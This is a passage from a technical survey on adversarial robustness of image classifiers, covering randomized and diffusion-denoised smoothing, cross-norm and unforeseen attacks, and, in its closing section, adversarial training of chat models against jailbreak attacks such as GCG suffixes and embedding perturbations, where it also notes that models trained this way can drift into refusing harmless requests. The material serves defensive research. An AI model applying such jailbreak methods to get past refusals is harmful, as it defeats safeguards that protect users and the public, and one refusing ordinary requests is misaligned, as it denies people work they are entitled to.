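A model trained only on clean photographs usually classifies the noisy copies badly, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images. Training on noise gave Goodfellow and colleagues' networks almost no protection, but here the guarantee comes from the vote, and training only has to make the base model classify the noisy copies consistently.

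Stability training works on that consistency directly. Carmon and colleagues used it for the certified version of their robust self-training, with the loss

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x,\theta)\,\|\,p(x+\eta,\theta)\bigr) .$$

The second term is the stability term of TRADES, with large random noise replacing the worst-case small perturbation. Random noise regularises less well than adversarial perturbations, but it suits smoothing because the certificate depends on the base model's predictions under exactly that noise.

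This stability term, like the one in TRADES, needs no labels. With σ = 0.25, adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three to five percentage points over the range of L2 radii. At an L2 radius of 0.435, which covers every L∞ alteration up to 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%. Interval training had reached 50.0% certified accuracy and 70.2% clean accuracy at the time.

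Training with extra images pseudo-labelled by a classifier that had learned from only 8,000 labelled images beat stability training on all 50,000 labels without extra images. Irrelevant images among the extra ones hurt stability training more than adversarial training, but stability training still gained noticeably when half of the extra images were irrelevant.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

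Salman and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training of the base model was not enough, because it teaches the model to resist small alterations of clean images, whereas the certificate depends on its answers to very noisy ones. They instead attacked the smoothed classifier. Write p_y for the probability that the base model gives the true class. With m noise samples η₁ to η_m, the attack looks for

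$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} \; -\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_y(x+\delta+\eta_i)\right) .$$

The order of the logarithm and the average matters. Suppose the classifier assigns the true class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.45 and a loss of 0.80. Averaging the two losses gives 3.5, nearly all of it from the second copy. An attack on the average loss therefore concentrates on making a few copies very wrong, although each copy has only one vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried that version and found it ineffective.

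Each training step draws m noise samples for each image and runs a few gradient steps on the alteration δ. It then adds each of the same noise samples to the altered image and trains the base model on the results. The attack may miss the worst alteration, but the certificate still holds because it comes from sampling the finished model.

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues compared their best network at each L2 radius with the best of Cohen and colleagues:

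| L2 radius | Noise training | Attack on smoothed classifier | The same with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19% |

The gains of 11 to 16 points are too large to result from choosing the best of many networks. The new networks' certified accuracy also exceeded the older networks' accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the new networks are more robust and not just easier to certify. Unlabelled images helped mainly at small radii.

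Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2, using only one noise sample per image and one or two attack steps. Clean accuracy sometimes fell slightly.

### Removing the noise before classifying

All these methods train a base model specifically for each noise level. Salman et al. proposed denoised smoothing in 2020, which instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base model, so the theorem applies unchanged. But the first denoisers were poor, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

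Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, combined it with an existing classifier and trained nothing. A diffusion model learns to recover pictures that someone has shrunk towards zero and mixed with noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta_0 ,$$

where η₀ is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls as the step t rises. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the picture. To match the two, the defence picks the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ² and multiplies the noisy image by √α_t. If σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's pixel scale, α_t is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.89.

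Diffusion models normally remove noise over hundreds of steps, but the defence runs the model once and uses its estimate of the clean image. This estimate is blurry but mostly faithful, whereas the full process adds fresh noise at every step and fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. In a small test on CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1, a newer sampling method that adds no fresh noise did better than a single run. It raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8% but ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

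*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports a similar problem on ImageNet, where the randomness added by multi-step denoising lowered clean accuracy. Voting over five denoised versions of each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further. On easy images, the extra vote makes the correct answer more consistent.

Training on a wide range of noise levels explains part of the diffusion model's advantage over earlier denoisers. Carlini and colleagues trained one diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range. At σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60.1% accurate on images denoised by the first model and 72.3% on images denoised by the second.

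Pretraining the classifier also helps. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, a classifier pretrained on a large set of ImageNet pictures reached 63.0% certified accuracy, compared with 55.7% for one trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on denoised images raised these figures to 65.5% and 63.8%, respectively.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, applied adversarial training to the errors that remain after denoising. If the diffusion model estimates the noise as η̂ when it was really η₀, the denoised image is

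$$x + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}}\,(\eta_0 - \hat\eta) .$$

The classifier therefore receives the original picture plus a multiple of the estimation error. Hedayatnia and colleagues start from random noise, adjust it with one gradient step to raise the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. The inner maximisation thus searches over noise instead of changes to the picture.

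### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The second column takes the best result at each radius from a list of earlier noise-trained networks that Carlini and colleagues compiled:

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best noise-trained network by 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 74% |
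| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 29% |

The off-the-shelf diffusion model gives large gains at small radii but falls behind noise-trained networks at radii of 1.5 and above. Carlini and colleagues claimed the best results for radii up to 2, but in their own list of results the model is one or two points behind in part of that range. They suspect that the model generates content from the wrong class when it removes high levels of noise.

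The 2025 figures are the highest at every radius, but they come from only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four to five percentage points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier on ordinary random noise, and their adversarial version certified one to seven more of the 100 images than this one at each radius. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 42.8% to 46.6% but made no difference at 0.25. It helps fairly consistently, but how much it helps on ImageNet is uncertain.

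No single classifier achieves a whole column of the table, because each radius has its own best noise level. Carlini and colleagues' results for each σ show the trade-off:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

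The zeros occur because the number of noisy copies sampled limits the provable radius. With 10,000 copies, the largest provable radius is about 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Getting certificates at a radius of 3 lowers clean accuracy to 60.0%, from the 88.6% that the same classifier reaches when no noise is added to the images.

Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images at large radii than Lipschitz networks do. At a radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images. By 2022, the best noise-trained network that used no extra training data had certified about twice that share.

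### What a certificate costs and covers

A Lipschitz certificate takes one evaluation of the network, while smoothing takes thousands. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies. Using a diffusion model to denoise the copies makes smoothing slower. Carlini and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds to denoise and classify one ImageNet picture on a faster processor, and at that rate 10,000 copies would take more than four hours.

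Predicting without a certificate takes less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture and was 65% accurate. It abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close to determine the winning class with a statistical test. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so an operator who runs the base model once per input to save time has no guarantee. Even with voting, an attacker within the certified radius may be able to make the system abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie. Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

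In 2026, Chistyakova and Pautov wrote that smoothing and its variants still gave the strongest worst-case guarantees. But they warned that smoothing could severely slow a medical or content-filtering service, or make it much less accurate on ordinary inputs, so they expected developers to look for alternatives.

### Why noise certifies only small L∞ radii

As with Lipschitz certificates, an L2 radius of R covers all L∞ alterations only up to R/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. The 56% that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.5 therefore holds for L∞ alterations up to slightly less than 1/255.

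At small radii on small images, this conversion still gives strong results. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Salman and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 68.2% and a clean accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 64.41% and 78.82% for MTL-IBP in CTBench. The conversion does worse at 8/255, which corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.74. Their best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75 was 25%, while MTL-IBP reached 35.41% at 8/255. The smoothing results hold with high probability because they rely on sampling, whereas those from interval training and branch and bound do not.

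One might hope that a different kind of noise would suit L∞ limits better. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that no noise distribution avoids the problem. Suppose some noise guarantees an L∞ radius of ε for every possible base model whose top class leads by a score gap of s. Then for 99% of the pixel values, the average squared noise must be at least a constant times

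$$d\,\varepsilon^2\,\frac{1-s}{s^2} .$$

The typical noise per pixel must therefore grow in proportion to ε√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice for how the guarantee scales with d.

To certify perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.9, the Gaussian noise must have σ = 1.36, which is more than the whole pixel range from black to white. For 4/255 on ImageNet, σ must be at least 1.9, even if the classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same label.

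Blum and colleagues concluded that the noise must eventually overwhelm the image as the dimension grows. Their theorem covers only guarantees that hold for every base model, so a proof that used some known property of a particular network might need less noise.

The conclusion also depends on how much noise an image can tolerate, and Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger images can tolerate more. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter. An image with 16 times as many pixels can therefore tolerate four times the noise, and the L2 radius can be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, so the L∞ radius stays the same.

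## How far robustness carries over to other attacks on image classifiers

The certificates and most of the attack results so far concern one perturbation set at a time, usually the one used in training. Nothing obliges an attacker to stay inside it. A trained classifier may meet five kinds of change that its training did not cover:

- A stronger search of the same perturbation set finds alterations that the training attack missed.
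- A larger attack uses the same norm with a bigger radius.
- An attack in another norm allows, for example, a few large changes instead of many small ones.
- Rotations, shifts in colour and printed patches can leave a picture's meaning intact although every norm rates them as large.
- Natural corruptions such as blur and fog come from cameras and weather, with no attacker behind them.

Adversarially trained networks usually keep part of their robustness against perturbations bounded in norms other than the one used in training, but they often lose nearly all of it when an attacker warps the image.

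### A stronger search of the same set

AutoAttack lowered the claimed robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only three percentage points. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a far worse case on MNIST. They trained one network against gradient attacks in three norms, with radii of 0.3 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1 (the sum of the absolute changes). Gradient-free attacks within the same radii cut its accuracy to about 50%.

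The network's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are blank, and an L∞ attack within the radius cannot raise a blank pixel above the threshold. An L2 limit of 2 lets an attacker change four blank pixels to full ink, which puts them above the threshold. But the gradient at a blank pixel is zero, so PGD, which follows the gradient, does not start raising it.

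Networks trained only against L1 or L2 attacks seemed genuinely robust to them. A network trained only against L∞ attacks had a lower training loss than those networks under the same L1 and L2 gradient attacks, because it masked the gradients that the attacks use. PGD training can therefore produce gradient masking by itself, although Uesato and colleagues found little sign of it in a CIFAR-10 network.

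### A larger radius

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each network against one of eight attacks at one of several radii. They then tested every attack at six sizes. A network's score for an attack is its total accuracy across those sizes, as a percentage of the total for the best networks trained against that attack, so a score of 100 means it does as well as they do.

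The table shows their results for L∞ training, with radii measured on the 0–255 pixel scale. The last column averages the scores for six attacks not used in training: L1 changes, warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, and artificial fog, snow and textured noise.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
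| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Training at a small radius leaves a network weak against larger attacks, so its L∞ score is low. A larger training radius fixes this but lowers clean accuracy, and beyond a radius of 8 it also makes the network less robust to everything except L∞ attacks. The network trained at 16 would therefore look better than the one trained at 4 to someone who measured only L∞ robustness.

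Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, tried to avoid choosing a single radius. Their network takes the radius as an extra input, uses it to rescale and shift its internal channels, and is trained on a range of radii. They report that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet it matched or beat separate networks each trained for one radius, with only 4.6% more parameters. It also worked at radii absent from training. The network can therefore be adjusted to the size of an attack, but the method doesn't address attacks of a different type.

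### Comparing the norm balls

The set of all changes within a given radius is called a ball, whatever its shape. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, four common limits allow very different changes:

| Limit | Largest change to one value | Largest L2 norm | L∞ radius fully covered | L2 radius fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 0.031 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
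| L2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.6/255 | 1 |
| L1, 12 | 1 | 3.5 | 1/255 | 0.22 |

The L∞ ball is a cube. Its faces are only 0.031 from the centre, but its corners, where every value changes by 8/255, are 1.74 away. An L2 ball of radius 1 therefore extends far beyond the cube's faces but does not reach its corners.

A certificate for the L∞ limit of 8/255 covers every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but none outside it. Raising a single value by 0.04 exceeds the limit, so the certificate guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.031. The network may well be robust to that change, but the certificate doesn't prove it. L2 certificates, in turn, guarantee only a very small L∞ radius.

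Networks do resist some attacks outside the ball they trained on. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at an L∞ radius of 8/255 and at an L2 radius of 1, then tested both with AutoAttack:

| Training | Accuracy under L∞ attack | Accuracy under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 49.0% | 19.2% |
| L2 | 39.5% | 47.8% |

The L∞-trained network loses more accuracy when the attack norm changes, as the geometry suggests. Its training covered only 3% of the L2 radius, while L2 training covered more than half of the L∞ radius. The gap was wider on 100 ImageNet classes, where the L∞-trained network's accuracy fell from 55.7% under L∞ attacks to 3.7% under L2 attacks. The L2-trained network's accuracy was 46.1% under L∞ attacks and 41.0% under L2 attacks.

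A second possible reason is that L∞ training penalises the L1 norm of the input gradient, however the gradient is distributed over the pixels. Suppose the absolute values of a gradient sum to 10. To first order, an L∞ attack of 8/255 then raises the loss by 0.31, whether the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 input values or over only ten of them. An L2 attack of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.09 if the gradient is spread over all the values and by 1.58 if it is confined to ten. L1 penalties also tend to produce a few large entries, as in the lasso. This may be why the L2 score in Kang and colleagues' table dropped once the L∞ training radius was large.

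Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* that L2 training was slightly worse than L∞ training against L∞ attacks but better against L1, JPEG and warping attacks. This held over a wide range of radii, so it did not depend on how they matched the two kinds of training.

### When robustness to one attack rules out another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that some problems force a choice between two kinds of robustness. They used the example of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. With the same numbers as before, two simple rules have these accuracies:

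| Rule | No attack | L∞ attack of 0.06 | L1 attack of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

An L1 perturbation of size 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1. A perturbation of the same size spread over the weak features moves their average by only 0.0002, compared with a mean of 0.03.

No classifier can resist both attacks in this setting. An L∞ attacker can take an input of class +1 and make its weak features look like those of class −1, leaving the strong feature alone. An L1 attacker can take an input of class −1 and change only its strong feature, so that the two results look exactly the same. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong for one of them, so its error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

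Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly equal conflict between robustness to L∞ perturbations and robustness to small shifts or rotations. If the features form a grid, shifting the image can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore every position where the strong feature could land, but then it depends on the weak features, which an L∞ attacker controls.

Like the original example, these theorems leave open whether photographs force the same choice.

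### Training against several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to include every expected attack in training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. One averages the losses from all the attacks, and the other runs every attack on each image and trains on whichever raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, they paired L∞ attacks of 4/255 with L1 attacks of about 7.8, and separately with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. The figures give the share of 1,000 test images on which neither attack in the pair succeeded:

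| Training | L∞ and L1 | L∞ and rotation or shift |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ attack only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Average of both losses | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Worse of the two attacks | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if the two did not conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Joint training works much better than training against either attack alone, but the jointly trained networks score about five points lower than a network that had to resist only the harder attack. They reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so their problem is generalising rather than fitting the data. More data might narrow the gap, as it does for a single norm.

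The computation for each training step grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) merges the attacks into one search. Each step of the search compares the steepest moves under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms and takes the one that most increases the network's loss. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 respectively, this gave 47.0% accuracy against attacks under all three norms together, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

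Training against attacks in a second norm does not necessarily help against attacks left out of training. When Kang and colleagues trained against L∞ and L2 attacks together, the average score on their six held-out attacks was 50.9, compared with 50.7 for the best L2 training alone, and the joint training took twice as much computation.

An attacker can also combine two permitted changes at reduced strength. For a linear classifier, mixing two norms gains nothing. If the full L∞ attack lowers the margin by a and the full L1 attack lowers it by b, a mixture with weights β and 1 − β lowers it by

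$$\beta a + (1-\beta) b ,$$

which is never more than the larger of a and b. This argument fails for rotations, which move features instead of adding to them. Tramèr and Boneh's networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Mixing L∞ and L1 attacks reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, but mixing L∞ attacks with rotations and shifts reduced it from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the latter mixture reduced it from 83.8% to 62.6%.

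### Warps, colours, patterns and patches

Shifting an image of alternating one-pixel black and white vertical stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel from black to white or white to black. The image still shows the same stripes, but for a CIFAR-10 image with values between 0 and 1, the change has an L2 norm of 55. Training on a norm ball that large would allow perturbations that destroy the content of most images.

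Robustness to warping barely carries over to norm-limited attacks, or the reverse. Kang and colleagues trained networks against an elastic attack, which bends the image smoothly by moving each pixel a short way. Training against strong warps improved robustness to strong warps but lowered accuracy under every other attack they tried. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ attacks was only 4.8% accurate under a warping attack. A network trained against warps was 53.9% accurate under that attack but 0.1% under the L∞ attack.

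The benchmark of unforeseen attacks now covers a wider range of such changes. In a later revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) expanded it to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023) summarises this version. Each attack is a function A that draws some effect on the image x, with adjustable settings δ:

$$x' = A(x, \delta) , \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

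In the snow attack, δ sets the brightness of each snowflake, and PGD adjusts δ to raise the loss. The norm limits δ rather than the change in pixel values, which can be large. The main score is the average accuracy over eight attacks, which include warping, snow, wood-grain rings, coloured polygons and coarse pixels.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, norm-based training helped, but not much:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average under eight unseen attacks |
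|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 63.9% | 7.9% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| L2, 3 | 62.8% | 12.2% |
| L2, 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% |

L2 training again carried over better than L∞ training. The network trained at an L2 radius of 3 was more accurate than the one trained at an L∞ radius of 8/255 on both unaltered and attacked images.

Adversarial patches are a separate problem because they may cover part of the image with an obvious printed pattern. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) uses detectors to flag patched images, and tests the detectors on patches absent from training. It notes that most of the convolutional networks fine-tuned for this task in earlier research generalised poorly, so unseen patches are difficult for detectors too.

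### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the norm ball with an estimate of how different two pictures look to people. They feed both pictures into an image classifier, record the activations of all its layers, normalise them and join them into one list φ(x). The distance between the pictures is

$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 .$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the usual min-max objective but limits this distance to ε. Since there is no simple way to return an image to such an irregular set, the training attack subtracts a charge from the loss instead:

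$$L(\theta,x',y) - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\, d(x,x') - \varepsilon\bigr) .$$

The charge is zero within the limit and grows steadily beyond it.

To check the distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers two pictures in turn and asked whether they were the same, collecting 14,000 answers. The average distance for each attack, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Unlike any of the norms, the distance was also similar for warps, recolourings and norm-limited changes that were about equally visible, so one moderate limit can cover all of them.

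The CIFAR-10 results include two versions of PAT. One computes the distance with the network that is being trained, and the other uses a fixed AlexNet. The last column counts only images that withstood all four attacks:

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
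| Worst of all four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The PAT network was trained on none of the four attacks, yet it did at least as well against all of them together as the network trained on all four, and it took about a quarter of the time to train. One drawback is that accuracy falls by almost 20 points under L∞ attacks, which ordinary adversarial training targets. On 100 ImageNet classes, PAT withstood five attacks together on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for L2 training.

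In Laidlaw and colleagues' tests on 100 ImageNet classes, perceptual adversarial training (PAT) raised average accuracy against unseen attacks by about 15 points. Kaufmann and colleagues also used 100 ImageNet classes but tested PAT on their own attacks, and found a smaller gain, from 22.6% for the best network trained on norm-bounded attacks to 26.2% for PAT. The size of the gain therefore depends a good deal on which attacks the tester holds out of training.

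PAT networks are also weak against the strongest attack that searches for perturbations with a small perceptual distance. That attack reduced the best PAT network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet. A network can therefore be robust to a list of known attacks but have almost no robustness to the wider set of changes that people would hardly notice.

### Blur, fog and other corruptions

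In 2019, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more accurate on images corrupted by noise or many kinds of blur, but less accurate on images with fog or reduced contrast. They attributed this to the trained networks relying less on fine detail, which noise and blur mainly affect, and more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog and reduced contrast affect.

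Kang and colleagues' benchmark had a similar exception, with L2 training substantially improving robustness to every held-out attack except adversarial fog. The attacker chooses this fog's shape to cause errors, but like natural fog, it covers broad areas.

Good results on random corruptions are weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can optimise the same effect. Kang and colleagues found that light snow with optimised flakes caused more errors than heavy random snow. Kaufmann and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-C, the standard set of corrupted pictures, tracked accuracy under their attacks before optimisation. After optimisation, the pattern of accuracy across networks was more like the one under norm-limited attacks.

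Changing the training attack can improve results on corruptions. PAT networks had lower error than other adversarially trained networks on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. *Generalist++* (2025) combines several learners trained on different tasks into one network, and reports better accuracy than other forms of adversarial training on corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Both comparisons are with other adversarially trained networks, so they do not show whether either method beats ordinary training on fog or contrast.

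### Larger models and better pretraining

Newer and larger networks have raised accuracy under unseen attacks, with or without adversarial training. The table gives Kaufmann and colleagues' ImageNet results, with a PGD attack of 4/255 in the fourth column:

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean | L∞ attack | Eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
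| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The best network overall, DINOv2, was trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, with no adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no resistance to the L∞ attack, yet it is nearly twice as accurate under the unseen attacks as the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Size contributed to this, as average accuracy under unseen attacks among ConvNeXt-V2 networks rose from 9.8% with 29 million parameters to 19.1% with 198 million.

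Adversarial training still helps modern designs. A normally trained ConvNeXt with about as many parameters as ConvNeXt-base was 9.7% accurate under the unseen attacks, compared with 22.3% after L∞ training. Scale has raised average robustness, but robustness still depends on the kind of attack. The L∞-trained ConvNeXt was 47.9% accurate under the wood-grain attack but only 2.5% accurate under the coloured polygons, where DINOv2 was 46.2% accurate.

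Data augmentation adds to the benefit of adversarial training. On the benchmark's CIFAR-10 version, L∞ training at 8/255 gave an average accuracy of 41.4% under attack. Adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns, raised this to 47.4% and also raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% under attack.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared starting networks more systematically, covering 40 pretrained networks, two training losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, or 1,440 combinations in all. It trained each combination against L∞ attacks of 4/255 and then tested it on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and eleven corruptions. Convolutional networks pretrained with labels on large datasets often did best, even though most recent work favours attention-based designs. TRADES did better overall than standard adversarial training,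 most clearly in large networks.

Starting from an adversarially pretrained network worked best when little computing power was available for fine-tuning, but its benefit was limited in the larger networks. The study focused on small training sets, and its largest network had about 90 million parameters, so the finding may not extend to networks the size of DINOv2.

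## How far robustness carries over in language and vision-language models

An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 and still have a valid image, but text has no equivalent small change. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, so tokens 500 and 501 may be unrelated. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of distance, because deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewording the whole sentence can preserve it.

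### Two substitutes for the norm ball

One substitute is a set of discrete edits. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that swap words for synonyms, introduce typos or translate a text into another language and back. Another set lets the attacker append a fixed number of tokens. A ten-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁴⁵ possibilities. Each is real text, but a gradient step from one token rarely lands on another, so the attack has to test many candidates.

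The other substitute is continuous. The attacker may move each token's embedding by an L2 distance of up to ε, so PGD works as it does for images. ALUM also perturbs embeddings, but to improve accuracy on ordinary text.

Neither the set of embedding perturbations nor the set of text attacks contains the other. A perturbed embedding usually matches no token, and an adversarial suffix adds positions that the embedding set does not include. Resistance to embedding attacks therefore does not guarantee resistance to text attacks, and only experiments can show whether it carries over.

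### Training chat models on perturbed embeddings

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that make the models comply. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, trained such models on perturbed embeddings and tested them with text attacks. Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attack is targeted: it looks for the perturbation δ that makes ỹ most likely. Their first method, CAT, then minimises the average of

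$$-\tfrac12 \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \tfrac12 \log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u) .$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary conversations, with request x_u and answer y_u. Without this term, a model can lower the loss by refusing everything. CAT uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

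The second term has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 3.5 but hardly changes what the model does. In early trials this term dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore clamp both adversarial terms once they fall below set values.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. Write p₀ for the original model. CAPO measures how much training has shifted the balance from the harmful answer to the refusal,

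$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\tilde y \mid x)} ,$$

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. The refusal should gain on the harmful answer by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and any further gain raises the loss. This finite target discourages the model from drifting far from the original.

CAT and CAPO both take ten gradient steps per attack. R2D2, an earlier method by Mazeika and colleagues, trains on text suffixes from an attack called GCG and needs 2,570 evaluations for each update. Its training run took 166 million forward and backward passes, compared with 234,000 for CAT and 553,000 for CAPO.

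### What carried over to text attacks

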